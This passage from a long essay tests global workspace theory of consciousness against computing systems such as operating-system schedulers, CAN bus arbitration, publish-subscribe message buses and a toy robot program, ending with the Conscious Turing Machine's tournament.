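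Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017) objects to the virtual machine itself. The blog argues that engineers use parallel processing only to get work done faster, so a brain with parallel hardware would gain nothing by simulating a serial machine on it. It also quotes an answer from Dennett, that the stream of consciousness is roughly serial and its ideas pass through "a Von Neumann bottleneck of sorts", but complains that he seems to assume only serial processing could produce such a stream.

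Simon's argument about coordination gives one possible reason for the arrangement. A body can walk in only one direction at a time, so when parallel processes would take it in different directions, one has to be selected first. A serial stage could do that even if it made every calculation slower.

The bottleneck in a computer is of a different kind from the one in a global workspace. Engineers call the limited channel between the processor and its memory the "von Neumann bottleneck". On a computer with one processor, everything passes through that channel, including the code that redraws the clock in the corner of the screen. The workspace is supposed to separate conscious contents from unconscious ones, and a channel that carries everything can't do that.

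### Selecting a process and selecting a content

Tomasik's account of Task Manager adapts a passage by Taylor Webb and Graziano, replacing its terms with computing terms. In the original, the brain encodes a stimulus as a representation, which competes with other representations for limited processing. In Tomasik's version, a process runs on the laptop and competes with other processes for limited resources. The two sentences have the same form, but a representation is one content, while a process is an activity that may involve thousands of contents. For example, a word processor may hold a whole letter, a dictionary and a list of recent changes in memory, and giving the program processor time does not select any sentence of the letter.

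The scheduler usually doesn't read those contents either. According to the Linux manual, in a copy hosted by the computing course CS50, it selects a "runnable thread". A thread is one sequence of instructions within a process. The scheduler chooses by weight, by the time already used and by the length of turn requested. All three could be the same if the letter contained news of a fire instead of a recipe.

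Interrupts also don't depend on the content of the data. While a laptop records sound, its audio hardware sends an interrupt each time it has filled part of a buffer, perhaps a hundred times a second, whether the room is silent or a window has just shattered. Breaking glass draws a person's attention because of how it sounds. Tomasik's comparison with bottom-up attention therefore works for the direction of the signal, from the outside in, but not for what determines whether the signal gets through.

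Some scheduling adjustments resemble attention more closely. Kim describes schedulers that raise a task's priority the longer it has waited, lower it as the task uses more processor time, and favour interactive tasks. A process that has used a lot of processor time therefore gives way to others, much as a conscious content in Baars's theory fades once it no longer gives the processors receiving it new information. But such a scheduler lowers the priority of a busy process even if its next result would be the most informative so far.

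Programs can also make scheduling depend on content. Under the current Linux rule, a process can request a particular length of turn, so a security program could request short turns whenever its camera showed a fire. Designers could have every program adjust its requests according to its own data. This is the best case for treating the scheduler as an attention mechanism, because selection would then depend on content. But the security program would only get to compute sooner, and would still have to notify the other programs about the fire by some other means.

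By default, an operating system makes it difficult for one program to read another's data. Each process has its own private set of memory addresses, which the hardware translates into locations in physical memory. If a video program tries to use an address that the operating system has not assigned to it, the hardware raises an exception, and the operating system usually ends the program. Programs can share data through files, shared memory or messages, but only if someone has arranged it. Running a word processor therefore does not make the letter open in it any more available to the video program.

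The interrupt from a key press conveys little more than the number of its source, so the handler has to fetch the key code from the controller. Some devices share an interrupt number, in which case Linux calls each of their handlers, and each checks whether its own device sent the signal. This is somewhat like Baars's search for a lost child, with a small audience of specialists from which the one that can help must be found. But the interrupt indicates only that one of a few devices needs service, and it doesn't reach the handlers for any other devices.

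Operating system designers often work to prevent global availability. Key presses, for example, were once closer to a broadcast. Under the X Window System, the long-standing display software on Linux and similar systems, nearly any program connected to the screen could monitor everything the user typed, including passwords meant for another program. Engineers came to regard this as a security weakness, and X's successor, Wayland, normally sends each key press only to the window the user has selected.

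### Notices that reach every program

Some messages do go to all or nearly all programs. When a Linux computer shuts down, the operating system typically sends all remaining processes a signal to terminate. A signal is a numbered notice, something like an interrupt for a process. A program can save its work first if it has its own handler for this signal; otherwise it ends. After a delay, the operating system stops any remaining processes with a signal that no program can block.

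This is a real broadcast to many specialised programs, and it interrupts what they are doing. However, its content is one number from a short list that programmers fixed in advance, so a signal could not contain the letter in the word processor. Ordinary signals of the same kind also merge if several arrive before the process deals with the first, so a program can't count them reliably.

The cores, or separate processing units, of a single computer also interrupt each other. Each core keeps a private record of recent address translations. When the operating system changes a translation, it may interrupt all the other cores so that they discard their old copies. The notice can reach the whole machine within microseconds and includes some information about which addresses have changed. But the cores all do the same thing with the notice, whereas global workspace theory requires modules that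 do different things with the same content.

When a phone is short of memory, its operating system can warn the applications that are running. A photo program might discard pictures it can load again, while a browser might drop the contents of pages that the user isn't looking at. One piece of information reaches many specialists, and each uses it in its own way. However, the operating system sends the warning when it measures too little free memory, without any competition between the shortage and rival contents. If the battery were also running out, the phone could send notices about both.

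Windows goes further at shutdown by requesting replies. It first sends each program with a window a message asking whether the session can end. A program with unsaved work can object, and Windows may then show the user which programs are delaying shutdown. A second message reports whether the session is actually ending. The replies to the first broadcast thus influence the second, which is a simple form of the feedback that Baars requires. But the question is always the same, the replies concern only whether to proceed, and no program can use the exchange to send its own question to the others.

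Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory of emotion contains a close parallel to these notices. In their theory, the mind's modules communicate through two kinds of signals. Propositional signals have an internal structure and can represent things. Emotion signals are simpler and, according to the theory, older in evolution. They represent nothing, but spread through the whole system and put it into one of a few modes, such as fear or anger. If someone who is home alone hears a door open, an emotion signal could prepare the whole system for danger before the person has worked out who is there.

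A low-memory warning similarly puts many programs into an economical mode without giving them anything to reason about. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's account, however, a full emotion in an adult normally also requires propositional signals to reach the top-level processor, which can then give the mode a meaning. They describe a speaker who leans forward and talks loudly but does not feel angry until someone asks why. A signal can therefore spread throughout a mind and change what it does while the person remains unaware of the anger.

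Global workspace theory requires a single message to combine the reach of an emotion signal with the content of a propositional one. Operating systems mostly separate the two. System-wide notices go almost everywhere but have a very small, fixed vocabulary, while files and shared memory can hold anything but reach only the programs that use them. To send arbitrary content to many programs at once, engineers usually add a messaging service on top of the operating system.

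## Broadcast: message buses and publish-subscribe software

Messaging services and shared wires can carry the same content to many programs or devices at once, which engineers often call broadcasting. The word can mean that an item is readable by all, delivered to all or used by all, and a system may achieve one of these without the others. Suppose a school is about to lose its gas supply for a day. If the head puts a notice on the staff-room wall, every teacher can read it, but those who stay away from the staff room won't. An email to all staff reaches everyone, including people who delete it unopened. The cook uses the information to change the menu and the chemistry teacher uses it to postpone an experiment, but the French teacher has no reason to use it.

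### Which kind of broadcast the theory needs

Baars writes, in a passage reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), that specialists with access to the workspace can broadcast to all the others "that can understand the message". He seems to be describing delivery, but the qualification could make the requirement too easy to meet. In an old car, the only part that can respond to the fuel sensor may be a lamp on the dashboard. A single wire from the sensor to the lamp then reaches every component that can understand the signal, but nobody would call that a global broadcast. The audience also has to be large and varied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accordingly describe broadcast as sending information to a wide range of modules for further parallel processing.

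A designer can translate a message so that more modules can use it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a workspace that turns information from one network into representations the other networks can use. Without some common format, a language module could receive a picture but not use it.

*Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) compares broadcast with a fire alarm. Like Baars's search for a lost child, an alarm has to reach people who can't be identified in advance, and they interpret it according to local conditions. Once a fire department has located the source of a community-wide alarm, it can send messages that are much more specific to the task. Baars and his co-authors suggest that, similarly, a broadcast lasting about 100 to 200 milliseconds reaches many areas of the brain, and that signals back from those areas then help set up pathways for the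 task.

By this standard, the comparison suggests that the theory needs an item to be delivered to a wide audience, in a form that each receiver can interpret in its own way. Making the item readable by all isn't enough, since an alarm audible only in one room would miss people who had no reason to go there. But not every receiver has to use the item, just as most people in a town can hear a fire siren and carry on with what they were doing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write similarly in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the selected information goes to all receiving processors, so that any of them can read it and act on it.

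Delivery still has to make some difference. In *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, Kanai (2026) makes this measurable by requiring that different states of the workspace produce distinguishable effects in the rest of the system. A message that every receiver discards would fail this requirement, however many receivers it reached.

### Who got the news in Hearsay-II

Every knowledge source in Hearsay-II could read the blackboard, but when something on it changed, the system alerted only the sources that had registered for that kind of change. Erman and colleagues name only two of the 13 knowledge sources that were triggered by new syllable hypotheses.

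The program that calculated credibility ratings received news of every change and ran at high priority immediately afterwards. But this program was only one receiver, and a broadcast sends each item to all receivers.

Hearsay-II's programmers had to work out beforehand which knowledge sources would need to respond to which changes. If a hypothesis turned out to be useful to a knowledge source in a way they had not foreseen, no alert went out. Once a condition program was running, it could search the whole blackboard for complicated patterns and might find such a hypothesis, but only if something else had triggered it first. This is why the fire-alarm comparison counts against using Baars's qualification to argue that Hearsay-II broadcast to every knowledge source that mattered, even though the changes each one registered for were roughly the messages it could understand.

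Even a triggered knowledge source did not necessarily use the new information, since its action might wait in the queue until the run ended. Hearsay-II therefore had a shared record that every knowledge source could consult and a notification service for subscribers, but not the kind of broadcast that global workspace theory requires.

### How a car's units compete for one wire

The controller area network, or CAN, is a stronger candidate. It connects a car's electronic units, such as those for the engine, brakes, lamps and windows, through a single shared channel. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) sets out the rules. The channel carries one bit at a time, up to a million per second, and a message can hold at most eight bytes of data, enough for a few sensor readings.

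In the standard format, every message starts with an 11-bit identifier, which describes what the data represent, such as engine temperature, rather than naming a destination. The identifier also determines the message's priority.

When the wire is free, any unit may start sending, so two or more may start at the same moment. They settle the conflict electrically. If one unit sends a 0 while another sends a 1, the wire carries a 0. Each sender compares the wire with the bit it has just sent. A unit that sends a 1 and detects a 0 has lost and must withdraw without sending another bit.

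Suppose the units for the brakes, the engine temperature and the fuel level start together, with the identifiers 0x120, 0x128 and 0x140. The prefix "0x" marks a number written in base 16, and in ordinary notation these are 288, 296 and 320. The units send their identifiers from the highest bit to the lowest:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
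| Brakes, 0x120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature, 0x128 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | out | | |
| Fuel, 0x140 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | out | | | | | |
| On the wire | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four bits of the three identifiers are the same. At the fifth, the fuel unit sends a 1, detects a 0 and drops out. It has to stop immediately because its next bit, a 0, would have overridden the 1s from the other two units. The temperature unit drops out in the same way at the eighth bit. The brake unit has detected the same bit it sent every time, so it goes straight on to the rest of its message.

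The lowest identifier always wins, because it has the 0 at the first place where it differs from a rival. The contest wastes no time because the winner never has to start again. The losers receive the winning message and try again when the wire is free.

This competition is much closer to global workspace theory than a scheduler's choice between programs is. The competitors are messages from units that work in parallel, and the winning message can reach all the units. This is almost the arrangement Baars described with megaphones, where switching one on switches all the others off.

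Every unit on the same network receives the winning message. According to a Texas Instruments description of CAN, any unit that needs the data can use it. Several units can act on the same message at once, and a manufacturer can add another unit without changing the existing ones. Cars often have more than one such network, so a message doesn't necessarily reach every unit in the car.

### How a receiver can veto a message

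A receiver can also stop a message that has errors in it:

1. The sender includes a 15-bit checksum, which it calculates from the rest of the message. Every receiver repeats the calculation.
2. A receiver that gets a different result sends an error flag, which is six 0s in a row.
3. No valid message contains six 0s in a row, because a sender that has sent five identical bits inserts an opposite one. The other units therefore detect an error too, and send flags of their own.
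4. All the units discard the message, and the sender automatically tries again. If nothing else goes wrong, the next message starts within 29 bit times of the error.

Bosch concludes that either all units accept a message or none do. An ordinary broadcast doesn't guarantee this. If one television set has poor reception, the others still receive the programme.

The specification itself contains exceptions, however. Each unit keeps a count of its errors. A failed transmission usually adds eight to the sender's count and a successful one subtracts one, so 16 failures in a row raise the count from zero to 128. At 128, the unit may signal errors only with 1s, which any other unit's 0s override. At 256, it must leave the network. These rules prevent a broken unit from blocking every message, but they also let a unit past the first limit miss a message that all the others accept. Senders also wait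 for one more bit than receivers before treating a message as valid. An error in that last bit can make a sender repeat a message that the receivers have already accepted.

The veto applies only to damaged messages. Suppose one unit reports that the car is standing still while another measures 50 kilometres per hour. If the report arrives intact, the second unit has no grounds to send an error flag and can only send its own measurement later. In Baars's theory, by contrast, contradictory contents compete until one drives the other out.

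CAN also has a positive signal. Near the end of each message the sender transmits a 1, and every unit that has received the message correctly overrides it with a 0. Several 0s look the same as one, so the sender can detect that at least one unit received the message, but not how many did or whether any used it. In Baars's theory, the feedback depends on whether the receivers can still learn from the message.

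### What CAN lacks

Designers allocate the priorities on a CAN network when they design the system, according to CAN in Automation's *Classical Controller Area Network (CAN)*, and these priorities do not change with circumstances. A temperature message has the same priority at 90 degrees as at 130. A designer can make selection depend partly on content by giving the unit a second, lower identifier for overheating. But the overheating message still has the same priority whatever the car is doing and whatever message came before it.

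No CAN message can change another message's identifier, which determines its priority. Attention in people works differently. In a well-known experiment, viewers who count one team's passes often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, the instruction to count passes first goes out to all the processors, and information about that team then has priority, so what the workspace held a moment ago affects what can enter it now.

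As a partial substitute, a unit can request data with a particular identifier, and every unit receives both the request and the reply. One message could lead a unit to query another, whose reply leads to a further query, much as the host planning a dinner party consults one source after another. But the program inside the unit determines what to request, and the request competes for the wire at its fixed priority like any other message. The network therefore allows a sequence of queries but does not direct it.

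A CAN message also doesn't persist. A message with eight bytes of data is about 108 bits long, plus any extra bits inserted to break up runs. At the highest speed, sending it takes little more than a tenth of a millisecond, about a thousandth of the duration that Baars and colleagues suggest for a conscious broadcast. The short duration may not matter in itself, since electronics is faster than the brain. More importantly, nothing keeps the message on the wire after its sender has finished. A sensor can send the same reading a hundred times a second, but it sustains the message alone, whereas in ignition the receiving areas help to sustain the content. Units can store copies, but each copy is private to its unit, so the copies don't form a shared workspace.

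Finally, the wire combines signals only by letting a 0 override a 1, and every calculation takes place inside a unit. This counts against CAN on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list, which requires the workspace to maintain and manipulate its contents, but not on Butlin and colleagues' list. CAN has parallel units, a narrow channel that they compete to use, and delivery to every unit. The main requirement it fails on Butlin and colleagues' list is state-dependent attention.

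### Messages for subscribers

Software for exchanging messages between programs usually works by subscription, a scheme called publish-subscribe. For example, D-Bus, a standard message bus on Linux desktops, has "broadcast signals", which name no recipient. It delivers them only to programs that have registered a suitable match rule, which describes the messages a program should receive. McVittie (2011), in *spec*, a correction to the D-Bus specification, explains that this avoids waking programs for signals irrelevant to them. If a laptop loses its network connection, the signal reaches a mail program that has registered for it, but not a calculator that hasn't.

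A message that names a program as its destination goes to that program even if it matches none of the program's rules, provided the security policy permits. Private messages therefore need no subscription, unlike "broadcasts". McVittie was correcting an earlier claim that programs received only messages that matched their rules.

CAN takes the opposite approach. It delivers every message to every unit, and each unit filters what it receives. Any activity on the wire wakes a sleeping unit. The practical difference may be small, though, because a unit can use a message's identifier to discard it as irrelevant before the main program does anything with it. That program then has no more information than a D-Bus program that never received the signal. By Kanai's standard, which depends on effects, a message discarded at the filter has not reached the unit in any important sense, and this may be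 true of many CAN messages.

A message broker is a service that receives messages from some programs and makes them available to others. Kafka is a widely used one, and Apache Kafka's *Introduction* likens this kind of system to the body's central nervous system. Programs publish records of events to named topics. For example, a record of a payment from Alice to Bob might go to a topic named "payments". Any number of programs, including none, can write to a topic or read from it. Kafka keeps each event for as long as its operator specifies, and programs can read the same event repeatedly.

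To avoid a bottleneck, Kafka divides a topic into partitions on different machines, so that many programs can read and write at the same time. A bank's fraud-detection software can read a stream of payments while its marketing software reads a stream of website visits, and neither stream displaces the other. Kafka guarantees the order of events only within a partition, so programs may see events from different partitions in different orders. One program may also be working through yesterday's payments while another reads the latest.

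The central nervous system also carries many signals at once, so the comparison is reasonable, but it does not extend to the workspace. In global workspace theory, one content dominates for a time and the whole audience receives it at the same time. An engineer could come closer to this by subscribing every program to a single topic and adding a component that admitted one event at a time. That component would select the events, and Kafka would only store and deliver them.

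| System | Who can read an item | Who receives it or gets an alert | Whether one item dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II's blackboard | Every knowledge source | Those registered for that kind of change | No, rivals remain side by side |
| CAN | Every unit, while the message passes | Every unit on the wire | Yes, for a fraction of a millisecond |
| D-Bus broadcast signal | Programs with a suitable match rule | The same programs | No |
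| Kafka topic | Programs with access, until the event expires | Programs that follow the topic | No, topics run side by side |

### The low-fuel light

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Lau and Kouider use a car's low-fuel light to show what making information more widely available would add. When the light comes on, they write, the car's other processors "remain uninformed and unchanged". The engine gets fuel as before, and the car passes petrol stations without stopping, even if they are on its navigation map. If the information were globally available, the modules could share it and work on the problem together.

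A message bus informs the units connected to it but does not by itself change what they do. If the fuel level travels over CAN, the engine controller and every other unit on that wire receive it, but each carries on as before unless somebody has programmed it to respond. Some cars offer to find a petrol station when fuel is low, but this further use of the information depends on a connection that a designer foresaw, as in Hearsay-II.

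Dehaene and colleagues also illustrate a fuller response with thirsty elephants, which can walk straight to the nearest water hole from 5 to 50 kilometres away. To do this, an elephant has to gather information from its senses and memory, choose the best option, keep to that choice over time, and coordinate everything else with it. They think bacteria may make simpler decisions through uncoordinated competition between systems that link sensing to movement. Such competition fails when an animal has to resist short-term impulses to follow a longer plan.

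A car that responded in this way would need several units to build on each other's results. Suppose the navigation system finds that the nearest petrol station is 40 kilometres away, and the engine controller estimates that the fuel will last for 35 kilometres at the present speed. If both results reached every module, the cruise control could slow the car, the climate control could switch off the air conditioning, and the engine controller could then calculate a new range. CAN could carry these messages, but the units would also have to be able to use results that their designers had not specifically connected to them.

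Dehaene and colleagues mention blackboard systems as an earlier attempt at this kind of flexible sharing, "similar in flavor to a global workspace". A blackboard would let the climate control look up the fuel level. But if it worked like Hearsay-II's, the climate control would be alerted only if a programmer had registered it for updates about fuel.

They treat self-monitoring as a separate matter. To make the best use of the warning, the car would also need information about its own capacities, for example that it can find petrol stations on a map. A car could have either self-monitoring or global availability without the other. For example, its modules might all share the fuel reading while none of them had an estimate of how reliable the gauge was.

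### Testing whether anything uses the message

An engineer can find out what ordinary software does with a message by reading the code. This is much harder with a neural network that has learned its own way of communicating. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a test for such cases.

One small language model has four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. One module stores who is holding each object, and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. A correct answer does not show how a network combined them. The message might contain the name of the person holding the football, whose location the receiving module then looks up, or it might already contain the final answer, which the receiving module passes on. Cutting the connection would make both kinds of network fail, so it would not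 distinguish them.

The test replaces the message with one from a different story. In the story the model is reading, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the replacement, the model's answer reveals what the receiving module did:

- "Room" means that it ignored the new message.
- "Kitchen" means that it passed on the answer from the other story.
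- "Hospital" means that it took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory.

The models gave the combined answer in 97 percent of 2,048 such cases, compared with 0.4 percent when He and Wu left the message unchanged. In another version, one message went to three modules, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. All three correctly combined it with their own information in 84 percent of cases. As with the fire alarm, each receiver interpreted the same message in its own way.

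Other networks had a workspace but did not use it this way. In one design, a single module could read all the facts. Two models of this kind answered every test question. Their broadcast reached the modules, but replacing it with one from another story changed none of 2,048 answers. In a further comparison, two models had the same connections and differed only in their training data. One passed on the other story's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the combined answer in all 512.

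He and Wu conclude that global workspace theory is at heart a claim about use, so finding a workspace in a system isn't enough. Butlin and colleagues leave this point open. The experiments also show that modules can use messages without competing for the workspace. In models that gave each module a fixed and equal share of it, the modules still combined messages with their own knowledge. CAN, by contrast, has a strict contest for the wire but doesn't guarantee that any unit will act on the winning message.

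An engineer could try a version of the test on a car by putting a false low-fuel message on the bus while the tank is full. If only the warning lamp comes on, every unit has received the message but only one has used it. If the navigation system also suggests a nearby petrol station, it has combined the message with its own information about the car's position.

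## Whole computers, and a small program that meets the four conditions

None of the systems described so far meets all four of Butlin and colleagues' conditions. The table applies the conditions to six of these systems. The kernel is the core of an operating system; it contains the scheduler and handles interrupts. Kafka represents message brokers in general.

| System | Parallel modules | Limited workspace with selection | Broadcast to all modules | State-dependent attention |
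|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | By design, though it ran one action at a time | No, rival hypotheses stayed side by side | No, only registered knowledge sources got alerts | Partly, because the blackboard affected priorities but was not a limited workspace |
| BB1 | Specialised knowledge sources, but one action at a time | No, new items displaced nothing | No, a change triggered only some knowledge sources | Partly, because a plan guided the next choice but was not in a limited workspace |
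| Clipboard | Yes, the programs | Room for one item, but the user chooses it | No, a program gets the item when the user pastes it | No |
| Kernel | Yes, the programs it runs | No, processes compete for processor time | Only notices from a fixed list | No, selection ignores what the programs' data mean |
| CAN | Yes | Yes, messages compete for the wire | Yes, within one network | No, priorities are fixed |
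| Kafka | Yes | No, topics run side by side | No, only programs that follow the topic | No |

CAN comes closest, meeting three of the four conditions. Hearsay-II would pass the broadcast condition if an item only had to be readable by every module. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction as the table, describing a blackboard as a passive store that agents have to keep checking and a workspace as something that transmits its contents to them. That description of a blackboard fits a clipboard better than Hearsay-II, which alerted some of its knowledge sources to each change.

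### Adding up the parts of a laptop

A laptop has a scheduler that selects, memory that stores and a message bus that distributes. The whole computer might therefore meet conditions that none of its parts meets alone.

Suppose a laptop is playing a film while its owner writes a letter, and the wireless connection drops. Within a few milliseconds, the scheduler gives the film program the next turn on the processor, memory holds the letter, and the message bus sends several programs a notice that the connection has dropped. Selection, storage and broadcast have all happened, but to a program, a letter and a network notice respectively. No content won a competition and was then broadcast to the modules, and the notice did not compete with the letter for anything.

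The laptop passes only if different items can meet different conditions. It fails if the same item must win the competition, be broadcast and influence the next selection.

### Why one item should fill all the roles

Butlin and colleagues do not state this requirement separately, but their conditions suggest it. The broadcast condition concerns whatever is in the limited workspace, and the attention condition concerns using that same workspace to query modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more explicit, because their list has the workspace process and broadcast the same representations that get through the bottleneck. They also look first for the role that makes an individual mental state conscious, and then count a system as conscious if at least one of its states has that role. On this approach, three states that each have a third of the role do not make a system conscious.

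The requirement also follows from what a workspace is for. If a robot selects a smoke warning as its most urgent message and then broadcasts the time, the selection has achieved nothing. We are also supposed to be able to use the theory to work out what a system is conscious of, as well as whether it is conscious. If the laptop were conscious, we could not use the theory to work out whether it was conscious of the film, the letter or the lost connection.

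But a very strict version of the requirement would exclude too much, because contents change form as they move. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that when information enters the human workspace, a pattern of activity in a module probably causes a different pattern with the same content. "The same item" therefore has to mean the same content, or something the workspace has made from it.

A broadcast may also have more than one source. In the main networks that He and Wu built, it is a weighted mixture of what the four modules offer, so there need not be a single winner. One module's contribution can still determine what another looks up, even when it is mixed with others. When He and Wu kept the swapped message in their swap test but restored the receiving module's original memory search, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

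The current content also cannot be the only influence on what comes next. Baars holds that a sufficiently important signal can break into consciousness while a person is absorbed in something else. The current content only needs to be one of several influences.

It is reasonable, then, to require that a winning content reach the modules in some recognisable form and affect what wins next. The laptop meets neither part of this requirement, and CAN meets only the first. The requirement also applies within a single component. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* describes an artificial agent whose workspace has a few slots. A new item goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites a fixed one if all are full. The agent then broadcasts the contents of the slots, although no item has won a competition to be there. The paper acknowledges that the design tests limited capacity and broadcast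 but not competition.

### A workspace spread over several parts

Defenders of the laptop can reply that the brain's workspace isn't in one place either. Baars and his co-authors argue that it must be a pattern of cooperation among many regions, not a single anatomical hub. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes it more likely that very different systems could have a workspace. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a "pure" version of the theory, on which consciousness arises wherever processes compete for the workspace and the system shares information widely and coherently, whatever the system is made of. It would be odd to accept all this but reject a laptop because its scheduler and message bus are separate components.

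The requirement concerns the path a content takes, not where the components are. A computer could compare contents on one chip, keep the winner on another and send that same winner out through a third. The laptop fails the requirement because its scheduler, memory and bus handle different things.

An engineer could connect a laptop's programs with a new service that collects a message from each program, chooses one message, sends it to all the programs over the bus and uses their replies to choose the next. The laptop would then have a workspace spread across its processor, memory and bus. The workspace would come from the new service, though, since every laptop already has a processor, memory and a bus.

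### Chips, processes and programs

What counts as a module depends on how we describe the computer. If we describe its chips, the modules might be the processor cores, the graphics chip and the network controller, which compete for access to memory. If we describe its running processes, they might be the browser, the film player and the word processor, which compete for processor time. If we describe one program, they might be parts of that program, which compete for whatever its author chose.

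We have to test all four conditions under one description, because a computer can easily pass by mistake if we mix these descriptions. For example, someone could count a hundred running programs as the modules and the von Neumann bottleneck, the channel between processor and memory, as the workspace, but the programs don't submit competing messages to that channel.

The brain raises a similar problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Juliani and colleagues (2022), who propose that what counts as a module changes from moment to moment with the activity of groups of neurons, even though the brain's anatomy stays largely the same.

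We also have to decide how detailed the description should be. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour a general description of how a system handles information, while others might require a neural network that ignites as a human brain does. But a description of only inputs and outputs leaves out too much. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* mentions a giant lookup table, which lists a response for every possible input. The table could respond exactly as a workspace system does, without any modules or competition. Someone who thinks the table still has a workspace needs a way to tell which patterns of input and output imply one, and nobody has developed such a method.

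Suppose a laptop runs a program that does have a workspace. The operating system treats this program as one process among many. The workspace occupies a small part of the program's private memory, and the scheduler may suspend the program halfway through a broadcast to run the film player. Running the program therefore doesn't make the operating system a workspace, just as installing a chess program doesn't make it a chess player. If the theory implies that anything on this laptop is conscious, it is the workspace program, which doesn't include the browser or the film player.

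Computational functionalists can accept that conclusion because they think only the computation matters, but supporters of integrated information theory cannot, because they hold that consciousness depends on the physical system's causal structure. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* reports that Findlay and colleagues (2024) analysed a very simple model computer simulating a small integrated network, and found that the computer's causal structure was fundamentally different from the network's. According to integrated information theory, running a workspace program would therefore not give a computer whatever consciousness a brain with the same organisation has.

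Even functionalists have trouble counting the candidates for consciousness on a computer. Two separate workspace programs on one laptop would presumably be two candidates. But a module of one workspace might contain a smaller workspace, or two workspaces might share most of their modules. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* points out that global workspace theory has no principle for deciding which of these nested or overlapping workspaces count.

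### A program with one slot

Within a single program, the programmer decides what competes and which modules receive the winner, so all four conditions are easy to meet. The program below is an example invented for this comparison. It runs on a small robot whose three modules are a battery gauge, a smoke detector and a map.

```
score = {battery: 0.7, smoke: 0.6, map: 0.3}

repeat:
    for every module m, in parallel:
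        message[m] = m.prepare()

    winner = the module with the highest score
    slot = message[winner]

    for every module m, in parallel:
        score[m] = score[m] + m.receive(slot)
```

In each round, every module prepares a message from its own data. The message from the module with the highest score goes into the slot and replaces whatever was there. The program then delivers it to all three modules. Each one does its own calculations with the message and returns a number, which may be positive, negative or zero. The program adds this number to the module's score.

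| Round | Battery | Smoke | Map | Message in the slot | What the modules do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | "12 percent charge left" | The map finds a charger and raises its score by 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | "Charger 40 metres away" | The battery gauge calculates that the charge will last and lowers its score by 0.5; the map has nothing to add and does the same |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | "Faint smoke in the hall" | The map finds a route that avoids the hall and raises its score by 0.5 |

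At the start, the map has the least urgent message. It wins the second round only because the battery message has made it relevant.

This program meets Butlin and colleagues' four conditions. It has three specialised modules that can work in parallel. The slot holds one of their three messages, and the scores determine which. Every module receives the winner. The first winner, the battery reading, also affects the next selection, so the robot in effect queries its map for a place to recharge. The fourth condition is the weakest match, because it mentions complex tasks and finding a charger is hardly complex. But a programmer could add fifty modules and much longer chains of queries without changing the main loop.

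The scores alone don't prove that the map module uses the message. A programmer could have written it to add 0.5 to its score whenever the battery gauge wins, without reading what the gauge sent, and the scores in the first two rounds would be the same. A swap like He and Wu's would distinguish the two versions. If we put "90 percent charge left" into the slot, a map module that reads the message will leave its score unchanged, while one that only checks which module won will still add 0.5.

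Stricter readings of the theory exclude the program even if the map does read the message. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list requires the workspace to process its contents, but the slot only holds a message until the next one replaces it. Dehaene and Changeux require ignition, and although the slot changes in a single step, the modules that receive a message do nothing to keep it there or to suppress its rivals. Baars also requires a self-system, which the robot lacks.

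Two other sets of conditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss would exclude it too. VanRullen and Kanai (2021) require modules with the kind of representations that neural networks learn, and a shared space trained to translate between them. Juliani and colleagues require a workspace that can interact with a changing set of modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject both requirements. They doubt that anything has trained the human workspace in this sense, and they find it implausible that a conscious being would lose consciousness just because its connections to its modules became permanent.

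Some philosophers think experience requires richly detailed representations, such as those of sight, and a number on a battery gauge has very little detail. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a person who lost all visual experience and kept only vague feelings of knowing would still be conscious, so rich detail may not be essential either.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

The robot's program has a practical fault, because if the modules had not changed their scores in round 2, the map's message would have won every later round and the robot would never have dealt with the smoke. The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum faced the same problem when they designed the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model based on Baars's theatre. They describe the model in *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022).

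The machine has more than ten million specialised processors and a short-term memory that holds a single "chunk". A chunk contains a short message, the address of the processor that sent it, the time, and a number that indicates how important the message is and whether it is good or bad news. At every tick of a clock, each processor enters a chunk in a knockout tournament. The winning chunk goes into short-term memory, and the machine immediately broadcasts it to every processor.

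Chance helps to decide each match. In the simplest version, if two chunks have importance *a* and *b*, the first wins with this probability:

a ÷ (a + b)

The winner then takes the combined importance of both chunks into the next match. With the robot's scores, suppose the battery message meets the smoke message in the first match, while the map message meets an empty chunk with an importance of zero. The battery message wins its match with probability 0.7 ÷ 1.3. It enters the final with a combined importance of 1.3 against the map's 0.3, and wins that with probability 1.3 ÷ 1.6. Its chance of winning the tournament is therefore:

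(0.7 ÷ 1.3) × (1.3 ÷ 1.6) = 0.7 ÷ 1.6, or about 44 percent

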